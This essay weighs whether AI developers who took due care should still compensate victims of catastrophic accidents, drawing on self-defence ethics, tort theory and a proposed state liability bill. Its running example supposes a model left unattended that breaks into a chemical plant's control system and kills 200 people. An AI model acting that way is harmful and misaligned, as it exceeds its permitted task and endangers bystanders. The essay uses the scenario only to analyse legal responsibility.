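But a lot of compensation gives the victim something good to offset a harm that nobody can undo, rather than preventing any harm. Payments to the families of the 200 dead would at best do this. Steel needs a case in which force also provides an offsetting benefit, and offers an elaborate one. Anja wrongfully ruins the left hand of Bert, a promising pianist. Another attacker then injures his right hand. If Bert reaches a hospital, he can have an equally good life as a squash player, but the only way to get there is to drive over Anja's arm. Steel thinks Bert is permitted to do so. This judgment is much less certain than the one about the bag, and Anja, unlike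 the developer, is at fault.

Even if Steel is right that force and payment rest on the same grounds, that doesn't settle whether careful people are liable, because both might require fault. Steel replies that legal systems generally let people defend themselves against someone having an uncontrollable fit, and sometimes make people pay for harm that wasn't their fault. This counts against requiring fault for both, although we might be allowed to use force against someone having a fit even if she isn't liable.

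Tadros explains the connection through duties. If a person has a duty that others may enforce, they don't wrong her by making her perform it, even if that harms her. A court that collects compensation is enforcing such a duty, and Tadros finds it hard to believe that preventing a harm and making up for it have very different moral foundations. He also thinks our duties have too many sources for any simple theory of liability to be right. An innocent bystander can be liable to a small harm if that would save someone's life, because she has a duty to rescue him. So a developer that isn't responsible for an accident in McMahan's sense might have other duties that justify making it pay something.

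### Quong's reasons for keeping them apart

Quong argues that the careful driver is not liable to defensive force, because by taking all reasonable care she has already borne the burdens morality requires of her. According to Tadros, Quong still thinks the pedestrian may kill her, because people have a special permission to favour their own lives. Quong bases liability on treating other people as though they lacked rights they have. Christie, in *Mortal Mistakes*, argues that Quong is wrong to dismiss culpability.

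Quong anticipates an objection based on strict liability, which lets careful people keep tigers on the condition that they pay if someone gets hurt. The objection is that perhaps people may likewise drive only on the condition that they are liable to force if their cars go out of control.

He gives two replies that Steel discusses. The first is that compensation and defensive force may follow different principles. The second is that a duty to pay can make a dangerous activity permissible because the law reliably moves the loss from the victim to the person who took the risk. Force doesn't do this reliably, since many victims can't use it in time and some people are much better at using it than others.

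Steel thinks the first reply is inadequate if the general case for similarity succeeds. Steel answers the second by saying that the unreliability of force is just a fact about the present world. If every car carried a device that could repel other cars that went out of control, and the devices worked only if everyone had one, it would be plausible to say that you may drive only if you install the device and accept the risk of being repelled yourself.

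This example shows that force could in principle play the role that compensation plays now, but that doesn't help anyone living near the chemical plant. They have no such device, and once the gas is in the air, injuring the developer's employees won't save anybody. The prospect of using force therefore doesn't make the developer's risk more acceptable to them, whereas a court that can collect $40 billion makes it at least somewhat more acceptable. Quong may be right that only compensation is useful here, even if he is wrong that force and compensation have different foundations.

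His second reply is also a problem for the developer, because if the promise of payment is what makes a dangerous activity permissible, a promise that leaves $60 billion unpaid may not be enough.

### How the same grounds can justify payment but not force

Steel relies on necessity and proportionality to explain why payment is usually easier to justify than injury. If that is the whole explanation, force and compensation should be equally justifiable when they burden the injurer equally. Steel tests this with a case in which Andy culpably injures Bill's leg in a car accident. Bill will lose the use of his leg unless Andy takes him to hospital within an hour, but Andy's own leg is stuck in the wreck, and he can free himself only by breaking it. Steel thinks Bill may break Andy's leg to get to the hospital, just as he could have broken it to prevent the accident. The two verdicts match, but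 Andy is at fault, so the case is weaker evidence about people who injure others despite taking care.

Dividing the loss is another option that defenders rarely have. If a wrongdoer ruins your leg and a replacement costs £10,000, a million people could pay for it with a penny each, and none of them would suffer a real harm. Steel doesn't think this possibility protects the wrongdoer if the victim can't arrange it. Suppose a lifeguard could save you by organising swimmers into a human chain but refuses. You may still harm the person who wrongfully put you in danger of drowning, if that is your only way to survive.

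Unlike the drowning person, a government can arrange for the cost to be shared, applying McMahan's remark about dividing the pedestrian's compensation among all drivers. Suppose ten developers run the same risk and each has $40 billion. The unlucky one can't pay for a $100 billion accident alone, but all ten could pay $10 billion each and stay in business. Defensive force can't be divided among them this way, because injuring nine other companies' employees wouldn't stop the tenth company's model.

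The possibility of sharing the loss can also weaken the case for making the developer pay. If the victims have their own insurance, the developer could argue that taking its money fails the necessity condition. Steel replies that compensation from the developer also corrects an injustice between the two parties, which a payment from the victims' own insurer doesn't do.

Steel isn't sure this is enough, because of a case in which a blameless person is about to break your leg and you have a potion that will heal it almost immediately. You may still defend yourself, but only in ways that harm him very little. If insurance were as good as the potion, a blameless developer might owe very little, but insurance plainly isn't that good for the people who died. It's also hard to see why the victims should have paid premiums for years to protect the developer from the consequences of its own accident.

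Courts also make fewer mistakes than people defending themselves. Steel argues that if two methods would enforce the same right and one carries a much smaller risk of error, necessity requires using that one, other things being equal. Private enforcement is also more likely to hurt third parties and cause public disorder, which counts against its proportionality. Bazargan reports a related argument by the philosopher David Rodin, who notes that defenders usually have a stake in the outcome, little time and incomplete information.

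But people needn't always wait for a court. As Bazargan says, nobody can be required to accept later compensation for something money can't replace, such as her life. The pedestrian has only a second or two, too little time to go to court. People worried about a model usually have weeks or months, and they are trying to assess a small probability from technical evidence, which a hurried private judgment is likely to get wrong. Steel's example of a stolen watch also applies. You may not break the thief's arm now if in ten minutes you can press a button that makes the watch fly back to you.

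Courts can fail the same conditions. Steel notes that if doctors have to pay for their mistakes, they may practise defensive medicine and give more patients worse care. A judgment that bankrupted an AI developer might hurt hospitals or other customers that relied on its models. That would be a reason to collect the money over several years or keep the models running under new owners, but not to let the developer keep all its money.

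A court can take a company's money without physically harming anyone, but defensive force against a company has to fall on people, such as its engineers, its executives or whoever happens to be in the building. These people may be much less responsible for the risk than the company is, or not responsible at all. McMahan treats harm to bystanders as a separate question of proportionality. He discusses Bernard Goetz, who shot four men who had menaced him on the New York subway in 1984. Even if some force against the men was justified, firing in an enclosed carriage also endangered the other passengers, who had threatened nobody.

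For these reasons, responsibility without fault is a much better basis for making a careful developer pay than for attacking its employees. It is still unclear whether responsibility alone is enough to require payment, and how much it would require. Even someone who accepted McMahan's whole theory would find that its conditions for using force were almost never met.

### Violence against people in AI

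On 10 April 2026, someone attacked the San Francisco home of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). A man accused of the attack appeared in court on 8 July, and the judge set a date for his preliminary hearing (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

None of the theories above could justify an attack like this as defence. The pedestrian may destroy the car because that will stop it from hitting him. Attacking an executive's home doesn't stop a model from running, and it endangers family members and neighbours who have no responsibility for the model. Altman's critics may believe he has behaved recklessly, and some are suing him for it, but even a culpable person is liable only to harm that would avert the danger.

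If the risk of human extinction is as high as Häggström believes, almost any effective and necessary measure could look proportionate. But the size of the risk doesn't make violence against an executive effective. The company would appoint a replacement, and its competitors would carry on training models. Violence would probably also make it easier to dismiss everyone who shares the attacker's worries.

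A law enforcing Häggström's own demand on developers could bind every developer in a country at once, so none could gain by ignoring it, and treaties could extend it to other countries. Developers would also know in advance what they had to do to avoid a penalty. A private attacker gives them no such notice, and no court has checked his reasoning. If a high personal estimate of the risk were enough to permit violence, people whose estimates were badly wrong would also be permitted to use it.

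People who want to prevent a disaster can use the law before it happens. A court can grant an injunction, which orders someone to stop doing something or make it safer. Steel explains that English courts have traditionally awarded money instead when the injury to the claimant is small, money would make up for it, and the order would be oppressive to the defendant. The deaths of 200 people would not meet the first two conditions. But a claimant who could show only a 1-in-1,000 chance of those deaths would probably struggle to get an injunction, and might do better with a regulator that could demand the developer's test results before a release.

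## Finding a reason why the risk-imposer should pay

The developer chose to run a model that it knew might break into other people's systems. The 200 people near the chemical plant made no such choice, so it seems obvious that the developer should bear the loss. McMahan says much the same about the driver. Burri thinks that showing someone is responsible for an outcome isn't enough to establish what she should have to bear as a result.

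### Gambles and meteorites

The philosophers Burri criticises rely on luck egalitarianism, the theory that it is unjust for people to be worse off than others through sheer bad luck, but not through their own choices. The driver might try to defend herself with this theory by saying that she was just unlucky.

Luck egalitarians reply with the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's distinction between option luck and brute luck. Option luck is how a gamble turns out when you could have anticipated the risk and declined it, as when you buy a share and its price rises. Brute luck is how things turn out when you had no such choice, as when an unpredictable meteorite hits you. Inequalities that result from option luck needn't be unjust, because nobody could gamble if society evened out the results of every gamble. On this view, the driver had bad option luck, like the losing gambler in McMahan's casino,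 while the pedestrian had bad brute luck, more like someone hit by a meteorite.

Burri finds this convincing only if the gambler had decent alternatives. Suppose a disability makes walking painful for the driver. She dislikes the risks of driving but would be much worse off if she stayed at home. The pedestrian loves walking and doesn't have a licence. It seems unfair to make the driver bear the cost of a gamble that she would gladly have avoided.

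The argument also fails if everyone is alike. Burri imagines a town where people have the same abilities and preferences and all drive about equally often. The driver chose to drive, but the pedestrian makes the same choice most days. The only difference between them is that her trip went wrong, just as flipping a switch went wrong for the homeowner whose light switch causes a lightning flash.

### Two sets of traffic rules

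Most societies are in between: some people drive a lot, some a little and some only take the bus. Burri asks us to choose between two sets of rules for such a society. Under one, drivers bear all the costs of driving, even careful driving. Under the other, the costs of careful driving stay with whoever suffers them. She stipulates that everyone has equally good opportunities under either set and can reasonably avoid the gambles it creates.

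Making drivers pay for the injuries they cause makes driving slightly less attractive, and leaving injured pedestrians to bear the costs has the same effect on walking. Luck egalitarians have no reason to prefer either rule, because they want people to live with the consequences of their choices, and the rules determine what those consequences are.

Leaving the costs on pedestrians might seem to let drivers injure people who never agreed to it, but Burri replies that it only lets them drive with due care. Some careful driving will predictably hurt people under either set of rules, and someone has to bear that harm. This won't satisfy anyone who thinks that breaking a person's leg is enough to create a debt. But that view relies on a belief about rights over our bodies, which would apply just as well if the driver had never had a choice.

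Burri concludes that the value of holding people responsible supports charging a risk-imposer only in a society that meets five conditions:

- People have substantively equal opportunities.
- They can reasonably avoid taking the risky gamble.
- Everyone knows that risk-imposers are expected to absorb the unjustified harm they threaten.
- There are moral reasons for charging risk-imposers that don't depend on the value of holding people responsible.
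- People differ enough that the risks aren't reciprocal.

She doesn't think that our own societies generally meet these conditions, for driving or for other permissible but risky activities.

### From force to money

Burri is writing about defensive force, but her argument about the traffic rules applies equally to compensation. A driver's choice to go to the cinema doesn't determine whether the driver should pay for accidents that happen despite careful driving, and the same is true of a developer's choice to run a model with due care.

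Her final conclusion is harder to apply to compensation. She suspects that only culpable people are liable to force, because she thinks liability to force shouldn't depend much on how just the surrounding society is. Few people think the same about liability to pay. What you owe after an accident can reasonably depend on whether your country has free hospitals, compulsory insurance or a public compensation fund.

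Burri also allows that a strong enough independent reason could justify charging risk-imposers even in an unjust society. Their choice would then add nothing to the justification. So anyone who wants to charge a careful developer should look for such a reason first and can then use the other conditions to check whether the developer has a fair complaint.

### Unequal risks

One possible reason is that the developer endangers other people far more than they endanger it. In *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory*, Fletcher (1972) argued that victims have a right to compensation when the risk that injured them was greater in degree and different in kind from any they imposed in return. Pilots flying close together expose each other to the same risk of collision, so neither owes the other compensation unless one was negligent. But if a plane crashes into a house, the plane's owner should pay, because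 houses don't endanger planes.

Fletcher bases this on a principle modelled on John Rawls's theory of justice, that we each have a right to as much security as is compatible with the same security for everyone else. Compensation substitutes for the security the victim lost. Where risks are reciprocal, making careful people pay would only replace the risk of being injured with the risk of having to pay for someone else's injury.

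Fletcher's theory covers the ship that damaged the dock in Duluth, since the dock posed no comparable danger to the ship. If two ships had tied up to the same buoy and scraped each other, he thinks neither would have owed anything. His theory also covers pure accidents, which Bazargan's cabin case doesn't. In an English case, water from a landowner's new reservoir burst into an abandoned shaft and flooded his neighbour's coal mine. The landowner had to pay, although he hadn't been negligent himself. Fletcher thinks the result would have been different in textile country, where reservoirs were common.

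On this theory, those who run a useful activity still have to pay its victims. A streetcar company might know that its cars occasionally jump the tracks, and that preventing this would mean much higher fares. Even if accepting some accidents is best overall, Fletcher doubts that the passengers should prosper at the victims' expense. He would let the streetcars run but make the company pay damages, which work like a tax.

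The main difficulty, as Fletcher admits, is deciding which risks offset each other. The risk from a neighbour's cat may offset the risk from your dog, but does a bicycle offset a car? Does everyone in the community have to dust crops before the risk counts as reciprocal, or only half? Whether a developer's risk is reciprocal also depends on how we describe its activity, since nearly everyone uses advanced software but only a few companies run a frontier model.

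This makes the theory hard to apply to a car and a bicycle, but it hardly helps the developer. However we describe what the 200 people were doing, it could not have caused the developer a loss of $100 billion. A bigger gap is that Fletcher treats the victim's right to recover as a separate question from whether this particular defendant should pay. He suggests that victims who can't recover from an excused defendant might have a prior claim on social insurance. Unequal risk therefore explains why the families have a claim, but the developer still has some room to argue that someone else should pay it.

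### Whoever profits should pay

The benefit principle fills some of this gap by basing the duty to pay on who gains from the risk. Around the turn of the twentieth century, England and the United States passed laws that made employers compensate injured workers regardless of fault. *The Theory of Enterprise Liability and Common Law Strict Liability* (Keating, 2001) traces enterprise liability to these laws. Under this theory, an activity should bear its characteristic accident costs, and the people who profit from the activity should share them.

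Many people find it fair to make the risk-imposer pay but have trouble saying why. *The Idea of Fairness in the Law of Enterprise Liability* (Keating, 1997) cites James Henderson's study of court opinions about defective products, which found that judges appealed to fairness more than to efficiency, but that those who relied on fairness found it harder to explain their decisions.

Keating's own explanation starts from a conflict between freedom and security. In *Strict Liability and the Mitigation of Moral Luck* (2006), he points out that we could hardly do anything if we were forbidden to put others at any risk, but that we also need protection from other people's risks. If you climb Everest, you bear the danger and also get to stand on the summit, but when a company takes a risk, one person may die while others enjoy the benefits. In *Principles of risk imposition and the priority of avoiding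 harm*, he argues that the rules for such cases must be justifiable to potential victims as well as to those who benefit. The families near the plant could reasonably object to a rule that left them with the whole loss while the developer kept its profits. The developer's customers would have less reason to object to slightly higher prices.

In *Businesses, Technological Innovations, and Responsibility*, Abbas illustrates the unfairness with an invented company deciding whether to frack for gas, which can cause earthquakes even when the company is careful. To judge an investment, the company takes the expected return, subtracts the 2% it could earn without risk, and divides the result by the variability of the return. If it owns the surrounding land, it expects a return of 8% with a variability of 6%. The ratio is (8 − 2) / 6 = 1, which is too low for it to drill.

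If other people own the land and the company pays only for negligence, the neighbours absorb some of the losses. The company's expected return rises to 10% and its variability falls to 4%, so the ratio is (10 − 2) / 4 = 2, and the company drills. The earthquakes are no less likely or damaging than before. Abbas concludes that a company that drills without compensating its neighbours uses them merely as a means to profit.

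Fletcher and the legal philosopher Ernest Weinrib resist arguments of this kind because they think private lawsuits should put right what one party did to another, not spread losses across society. Keating replies that enterprise liability depends on what the enterprise did, since the enterprise pays only for harm its own activities cause. Even if the objection is right, it applies only to courts, so a legislature could still adopt the benefit principle.

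A more serious objection is that others besides the company benefit. People heat their homes with the gas, and some of them may live on the land that shook. If everyone who benefits should contribute, perhaps the victims should too, and this problem is much larger for AI.

### Less harm overall

A charge might also prevent accidents. Simons (2009), in *The Restatement (Third) of Torts and Traditional Strict Liability*, distinguishes its effect on how carefully people act from its effect on how much they engage in a dangerous activity. If careless people already pay, charging careful people too adds little incentive to take care. The extra charge helps mainly when carelessness is hard to prove, as when an explosion destroys the evidence that a blaster used too much dynamite. Simons considers this a weak reason for strict liability, because a court could instead require the blaster to prove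 that he was careful.

The effect on the amount of activity matters more. A court can judge whether a driver serviced her brakes, but it can't easily judge whether she should have taken the trip at all. If she has to pay even for blameless accidents, she has a reason to ask that question herself. A developer in the same position might ask whether its model should run unattended overnight, and for which customers.

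Burri mentions this as the sort of independent reason that could support charging risk-imposers. She also cites the philosopher Seth Lazar's worry that if people could use force against blameless drivers, they might start carrying weapons to protect themselves, and everyone might be worse off. This counts against force but not against compensation, since people don't need weapons to claim compensation.

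The best objection to a charge is that it might discourage activities that do more good than harm. Abbas replies that if the product is worth more to society than it costs, people should be willing to pay a higher price for it. This doesn't follow, because the people who benefit may not be the ones who pay. If a scientist uses a model to find a new drug, most of the benefit may go to patients who have never paid the model's developer anything, so the developer can't charge them more. A developer that has to pay for all the harm but receives only some of the benefit may do less than would be best for society.

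Abbas also suggests that the government could help people pay for products it considers valuable, and this is a better answer. The public would then pay for the benefits it receives, and the victims would still get their money.

Preventing harm is an incomplete reason for compensation, however. A company with $40 billion has little reason to worry about the last $60 billion of a $100 billion loss. A fine paid to the government would also discourage the developer just as much as a payment to the families, so we need one of the fairness arguments to explain why the families should receive the money.

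### A few developers and a billion users

Frontier AI clearly meets Burri's condition that the risks aren't reciprocal, because a few companies run the most capable models and an accident could hurt almost anyone.

No existing society has equal opportunities, but this gives the developer little reason to complain. Burri's disabled driver deserves sympathy because she has to take risks to live as well as her neighbours do. A company with $40 billion isn't in her position, and neither are most of the people who own or run it. Burri adds that charging the better-off party can be fairer because it makes opportunities more equal, though this reason doesn't depend on responsibility.

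A better argument for the developer is that more than a billion people now use AI. It could adapt Bazargan's explanation of why careful drivers don't have to pay, and argue that its models benefit even people who don't use them.

American tort law offers some support. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of that law discussed by Simons, would impose strict liability on an activity only if it is uncommon and remains significantly dangerous even when everyone takes reasonable care. Its drafters explain that when a large part of the community does something risky, such as driving, the people who do it impose the risks on each other.

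But hardly any of the billion people using AI are developing it. Someone who asks a chatbot to improve an email creates no danger to a chemical plant. The danger comes from a developer training and releasing a model that can break into the plant's control system. A business that leaves such a model unattended also adds to the risk, so it may owe a share.

The drafters also dropped the previous edition's rule that an activity's value to the community counts against strict liability. This fits Fletcher's view that people who carry on a worthwhile activity can still owe compensation to those it harms.

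Under another of the *Restatement*'s rules, strict liability doesn't protect someone who gets hurt because she approached the danger to obtain a benefit. This helps to separate users from bystanders. Suppose a factory owner uses the developer's model to run his machines, and it wrecks them. He wanted the model's benefits and could have negotiated over who would pay if it failed, so he has a weaker claim to compensation if the developer wasn't at fault. He could still sue if the developer had been careless.

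The people living near the plant didn't approach anything. Some have never used AI, like villagers who live beside a road but never travel on it. Others may use the developer's chatbot every day. Suppose a nurse who uses it to plan her meals dies in the gas leak. She benefited from the product, but her meal plans had nothing to do with her death and were not a fair exchange for it.

If AI does benefit nearly everyone, that is a reason to share the cost widely rather than leave all of it with 200 families. Charging the developer is one way to do this, because the developer can raise its prices. If it had 100 million paying customers, an extra dollar a year from each would bring in $100 million, which is the example's expected loss before the precaution is taken.

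Without insurance, an individual driver can't spread her losses like this. Keating borrows a story from the philosopher Jeremy Waldron about two drivers who glance at a sale in a shoe shop window. One gets home safely, but the other hits a motorcyclist, who sues him for $5 million, enough to bankrupt him. Keating prefers charging activities to charging individuals partly because doing so makes such luck matter less. Bazargan's explanation may therefore be a good reason not to ruin a careful driver, but it is a much weaker reason to spare a company that can pass the cost on.

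### Whether rivals make the risk unavoidable

A developer isn't excused from paying for harm just because abstaining wouldn't have made anyone safer. This may be all it means when it says that it couldn't reasonably abstain because its rivals would build the same model anyway. Suppose a demolition firm blasts carefully, but a rock flies through your roof. You would expect the firm to pay for the damage even if a competitor would otherwise have taken the job, because you would have expected the same of the competitor.

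The developer might instead mean that abstaining would ruin it. Burri counts an alternative to a permissible activity as reasonable if it doesn't leave the person with significantly worse opportunities for welfare. A company has no welfare of its own, so we should consider the opportunities of its people. Its engineers could find other good jobs, and its investors could put their money elsewhere. The company could also sell less capable models, though it might earn much less.

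Fletcher excuses people who act under compulsion. In one of his cases, a gunman threatened a cab driver, who jumped out while the cab was still moving and endangered pedestrians. Staying in the cab would have been a lot to ask of him. Competition puts far less pressure on a developer. Abbas argues that companies respond to competition by calculating which risks are worth taking for the profit, so the pressure explains why they take a risk, but they still choose to take it.

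If only one developer had to pay the charge, it might lose customers to rivals that were no safer, and the total risk might not fall. This is a good reason to charge every developer that imposes the same risk. Each developer would also lose less by slowing down if its rivals faced the same charge.

The objection is stronger when a developer can show that it is much more careful than the companies that would replace it. Its presence may then reduce the total risk, and a charge that drove it out could cause more deaths than it prevented. But the developer would still owe its victims, who bore an unequal share of the risk for a business they didn't profit from, just as the hiker in the cabin owes for the window she was right to break. A government that wants to keep such a developer in business could subsidise it, but would need to check that it really is more careful, since every developer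 has a reason to say that its rivals are worse.

### Whether the developer had notice of the charge

The developer could also complain that nobody told it careful companies would have to pay. Burri takes such complaints seriously, because holding people to their choices means holding them to consequences they could reasonably have expected, so knowing about a danger isn't enough. A careful driver knows she might hit someone, but under the present rules she doesn't expect to pay if she does.

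Fletcher's excuse of unavoidable ignorance doesn't cover this complaint. He describes a man who honked his horn in dense fog to warn a tugboat away from the shore. The captain, who was expecting a signal to guide him into port, steered toward the sound and ran aground. The man had no way of knowing about the signal. A developer with a published risk plan knew about the danger and at most didn't know what it would have to pay.

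The developer also had some warning that it might have to pay for harm even if it was careful. Careful blasters already do, and the *Restatement*'s test for strict liability doesn't depend on the kind of technology. The developer's lawyers could have seen that a court might apply the test to frontier models, though they couldn't have been sure.

For future accidents, a legislature can remove the complaint by announcing the rule and the date it takes effect. This would also cover models already in use, because a developer that keeps running one after that date has made a new choice, knowing what it may have to pay.

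The developer has its strongest complaint when the accident happened before anyone announced a rule. Charging it retrospectively can't change what it did, and it made its choice without knowing the cost. But the families near the plant had no notice that they would have to bear the loss either, and most had no practical way to avoid it. The unequal risk and the developer's profits are still reasons to make it pay, though weaker ones than if it had known the terms in advance.

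## Setting compensation

Unequal risk and the profits from running a model are reasons to charge even a careful developer, but a legislature still has to choose what triggers a payment, how large it is, who pays it and who receives it.

### What triggers a payment

If payment requires fault, the developer in the example owes nothing for the gas leak as long as it took every reasonable precaution. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence law is adequate if reasonable care can't eliminate the danger that AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves) pose to third parties. In the example, a 1-in-2,000 chance of disaster remains each year even with the $30 million precaution, and a fault rule leaves the people near the plant to bear all of that risk.

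Strict liability moves that remaining risk to the developer, because the families have to prove only that its model caused the leak. But nobody pays until people have died, and by then money can't help them.

The philosopher David McCarthy proposes that compensation be owed earlier, when the risk is imposed. As Handfield and Pisciotta explain in *Is the Risk–Liability Theory Compatible with Negligence Law?*, he holds that each of us has a right that other people not impose risks of harm on us, and that someone who infringes a right generally owes compensation to the person who holds it. The developer would therefore owe people compensation for running the model, whether or not it ever hurt them.

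In McCarthy's main example, scientists running an experiment in a hospital accidentally expose a visitor, Jones, to radiation that slightly raises her chance of an incurable cancer. She won't find out for some time whether she has it. If a court waits until she is dying, no sum will make up for the loss of her life. But the added risk is so small that she might have accepted it beforehand for a modest payment, so the scientists can compensate her for the risk much more easily than for the cancer.

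### Pricing the risk

The most direct method is to pay the expected loss in advance. Someone who exposes you to a one-in-ten chance of losing $100 gives you $10. The developer's model creates an expected loss of $100 million a year, so the developer would owe that much every year, or $50 million if it adopted the precaution. Since the precaution costs $30 million, adopting it would save the developer money.

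The recipients might hardly notice the money. If all 340 million Americans were equally exposed, each would get about 29 cents a year, which may be less than it costs to send. But if only a million people living near chemical plants were exposed, each would get $100.

Under what McCarthy calls the Natural Lottery rule, the developer can also compensate people for a risk by guaranteeing full compensation to anyone its model harms. The developer pays nothing unless harm occurs. The guarantee is worth as much as the expected harm, so the people at risk are no worse off in expectation.

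This looks like strict liability, but McCarthy's reasoning goes further because a guarantee is worth only what the guarantor can pay. The developer can cover $40 billion of a $100 billion loss, so its guarantee offsets $40 million of the $100 million in annual expected harm. If McCarthy is right, the developer still owes the other $60 million every year, even if nothing goes wrong.

Another of McCarthy's rules, Risk Proportionality, helps when nobody can tell who caused the harm. Suppose a company carelessly exposes people to a chemical that raises their chance of cancer from 10% to 15%. The company has probably caused a third of the cancers among them, but no patient can show that it caused hers. Under this rule, the company pays a third of each patient's loss. Similarly, if four developers' models had been active in the chemical plant's network and created equal risks, and the logs were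 lost, each developer would owe $25 billion.

Handfield and Pisciotta add their own rule, under which everyone who imposes a risk owes a contribution equal to the expected harm, and the money goes to whoever gets hurt. Suppose ten developers like the one in the example each paid $100 million a year into a fund. Together they would cause one $100 billion accident per century on average, so the fund would balance in the long run. But if the accident happened in the third year, the fund would have only $3 billion to pay out.

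### Objections to charging for risk

McCarthy's theory seems to clash with negligence law, because courts don't normally award damages for a risk that caused no harm. They come closest in cases like *Summers v. Tice* (1948), but even there the plaintiff had been injured. Two hunters had both fired carelessly toward him, and because he couldn't prove whose shot had hit him, the court shifted the burden of proof to them.

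The legal philosopher Arthur Ripstein argues that a theory based on risk can't explain why carelessness is the basis of liability, or why damages match the victim's loss. Handfield and Pisciotta think it can explain both. They argue that damages match the loss because a guarantee of full payment is itself compensation for the risk. They also argue that McCarthy can treat the ordinary dangers of careful behaviour as the baseline, so that only careless people count as "imposing a risk".

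That definition removes the clash, but it also implies that a careful developer imposes no risk and so owes the people near the plant nothing. To charge careful developers, McCarthy has to admit that his theory departs from negligence law, as strict liability for blasting does.

Stephen Perry, another legal philosopher, doubts that a risk is a harm. Suppose someone playing Russian roulette points a revolver at you and pulls the trigger, but the chamber is empty. If the laws of physics had already determined which chamber would come up, the objective chance of your death was zero, even though he seems to have imposed a one-in-six risk. Handfield and Pisciotta agree that a risk isn't a harm, but reply that imposing one can still wrong you, judged by the evidence the player had when he pulled the trigger.

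This is convincing for the revolver, because everyone agrees on the odds, but there is no such agreement about a frontier model. If the developer estimates the annual chance of the accident at 1 in 10,000 and a regulator estimates it at 1 in 100, the annual payment is $10 million by the first estimate and $1 billion by the second. Under strict liability, a court can wait to see what the accident costs. Handfield and Pisciotta themselves consider the difficulty of measuring risks a good reason to use the Natural Lottery rule in most cases. Strict liability is therefore the more practical trigger for compensation, though McCarthy's theory gives us a reason to care whether the developer's guarantee is reliable.

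### Full or partial compensation

On what Karhu calls the stringent view in *Proportionality in the Liability to Compensate*, the developer must pay for everything its victims lost. Karhu thinks this is sometimes too harsh. Suppose you carelessly break a neighbour's mailbox and can pay for the repair only by selling a kidney. Few people would think you must sell it. But it would be too lenient to say that you never have to bear a cost greater than your neighbour's gain. If you owe him $1,000 for some damage and sending it costs you $100 in bank fees, you should still pay, even though the total cost to you is $1,100.

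Karhu uses the ethics of self-defence to set a limit on compensation. He argues that someone is liable to bear a cost to compensate for an injury if and only if she would have been liable to bear the same cost to prevent it. Suppose you may break an attacker's leg, but not both his legs, to stop him from breaking your wrist. Then, if he breaks your wrist, you can demand compensation equivalent to one broken leg, but not to two.

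He argues that if defence could impose a greater burden on an attacker than compensation could, a disabled person who couldn't fight back would have less protection than someone who could. But if compensation could impose the greater burden, people would have a reason to let themselves get hurt and collect afterwards.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg's case of a hiker who burns a cabin's furniture looks like a counterexample, because the owner may charge the hiker afterwards but may not keep him out. Karhu replies that this compares different burdens. Being kept out would kill the hiker, while the bill makes him pay for a door and some furniture. The right comparison is with charging him the same amount on his way in, and an owner who fitted a credit card machine to the door for use in blizzards wouldn't wrong anyone.

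Karhu's thesis makes Bazargan's percentage rule harder to apply to force but not to money, so it does little to protect a developer from a large bill. Paying money rarely creates the disproportion that worries Karhu, because a dollar is usually worth at least as much to a bereaved family as to the developer's shareholders. A hurried sale of assets might be an exception. If the developer's $40 billion of assets fetched only $25 billion, its owners would lose far more than the victims gained, and a careful developer could reasonably ask for more time to pay.

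Karhu also thinks that being able to compensate a victim partially can excuse someone from compensating her fully. Suppose you would lose 40 units of wellbeing by restoring all 10 units your victim lost, but only 10 by restoring 9 of them. It may be too much to ask you to give up another 30 so that she can regain the last one. Even when you would lose the same amount for each unit restored, he thinks you may be allowed to stop once giving up more would leave you very badly off.

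This is a good reason to spare a driver who would lose her home, but a company has no wellbeing, and its shareholders can generally lose only what they invested. Employees may lose their jobs, but a government can help them without reducing what the victims receive. Scaling the bill to the developer's share of responsibility is no better, because, like Bazargan's cap, it would leave the rest of the loss with the victims. So the developer should owe full compensation, even if it can't pay it.

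### A model bill for catastrophes

On 24 July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce the risks of advanced AI, published a bill for American states to adopt. In *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, Tsalidis (2026) argues that developers of the most powerful models should face the same strict liability as anyone else who engages in an ultrahazardous activity.

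The bill's text, which Tsalidis sets out in the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, covers companies that have used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run and control a model capable of catastrophic harm. States can change that figure. Passive investors are exempt. Harm counts as catastrophic if a model causes any of the following:

- the deaths of at least 100 people
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
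- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of property damage within twelve months

The gas leak qualifies because it killed 200 people. Deaths from separate incidents are counted together, so four leaks that killed 30 people each would also qualify if one developer's models caused them all within a year. But a leak that killed 99 people and did $900 million of damage might not qualify, unless a court decided that it had disrupted critical infrastructure. If it didn't qualify, the families would have to rely on existing law, although each had lost as much as any family in the larger accident. High thresholds may make the bill easier to pass, but they are hard to justify to those families.

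Above the thresholds, the developer owes compensation however careful it was. It can't defend itself by showing that the model acted autonomously or contrary to its design. In the example, it would owe the whole loss, and the bill doesn't require it to insure the part it can't pay.

If several frontier developers contributed to the model, each is liable for the whole sum. Suppose the developer in the example trained the original model, and a rival with $120 billion retrained it to run industrial equipment. The families could collect all $100 billion from the rival. If a court attributed 30% of the harm to the rival, it could claim $70 billion back from the developer but would receive at most $40 billion, leaving it to bear at least $60 billion, twice its share. That is hard on the rival, but unlike the families, it chose to build on another company's model and could have checked that company's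 safety and finances first.

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run or alter the model. The bill makes them strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophes that the model, or anything derived from it, causes within five years of release. These developers can't control what others do with the weights, but that is a weak reason for leniency, because they gave up that control knowingly and can't recall the weights if they turn out to be dangerous.

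Tsalidis's limits are a reasonable compromise, though someone could use the weights to attack a plant as easily in the sixth year as in the fifth. The drafting needs work because it doesn't make clear whether the open-weight clause replaces the general rule, which has neither limit, or adds to it. The bill also never defines the "high-capability AI model" to which the clause applies.

### Whether to exempt deployers

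A deployer is a business that uses a developer's model, like the one that left the model running unattended before the gas leak. The bill exempts independent deployers from its new liability, along with distributors, cloud providers, ordinary users and universities. Other law still applies to them, so the families could sue the business for negligence. Developers couldn't use contracts to make their customers reimburse them for what they owe under the bill.

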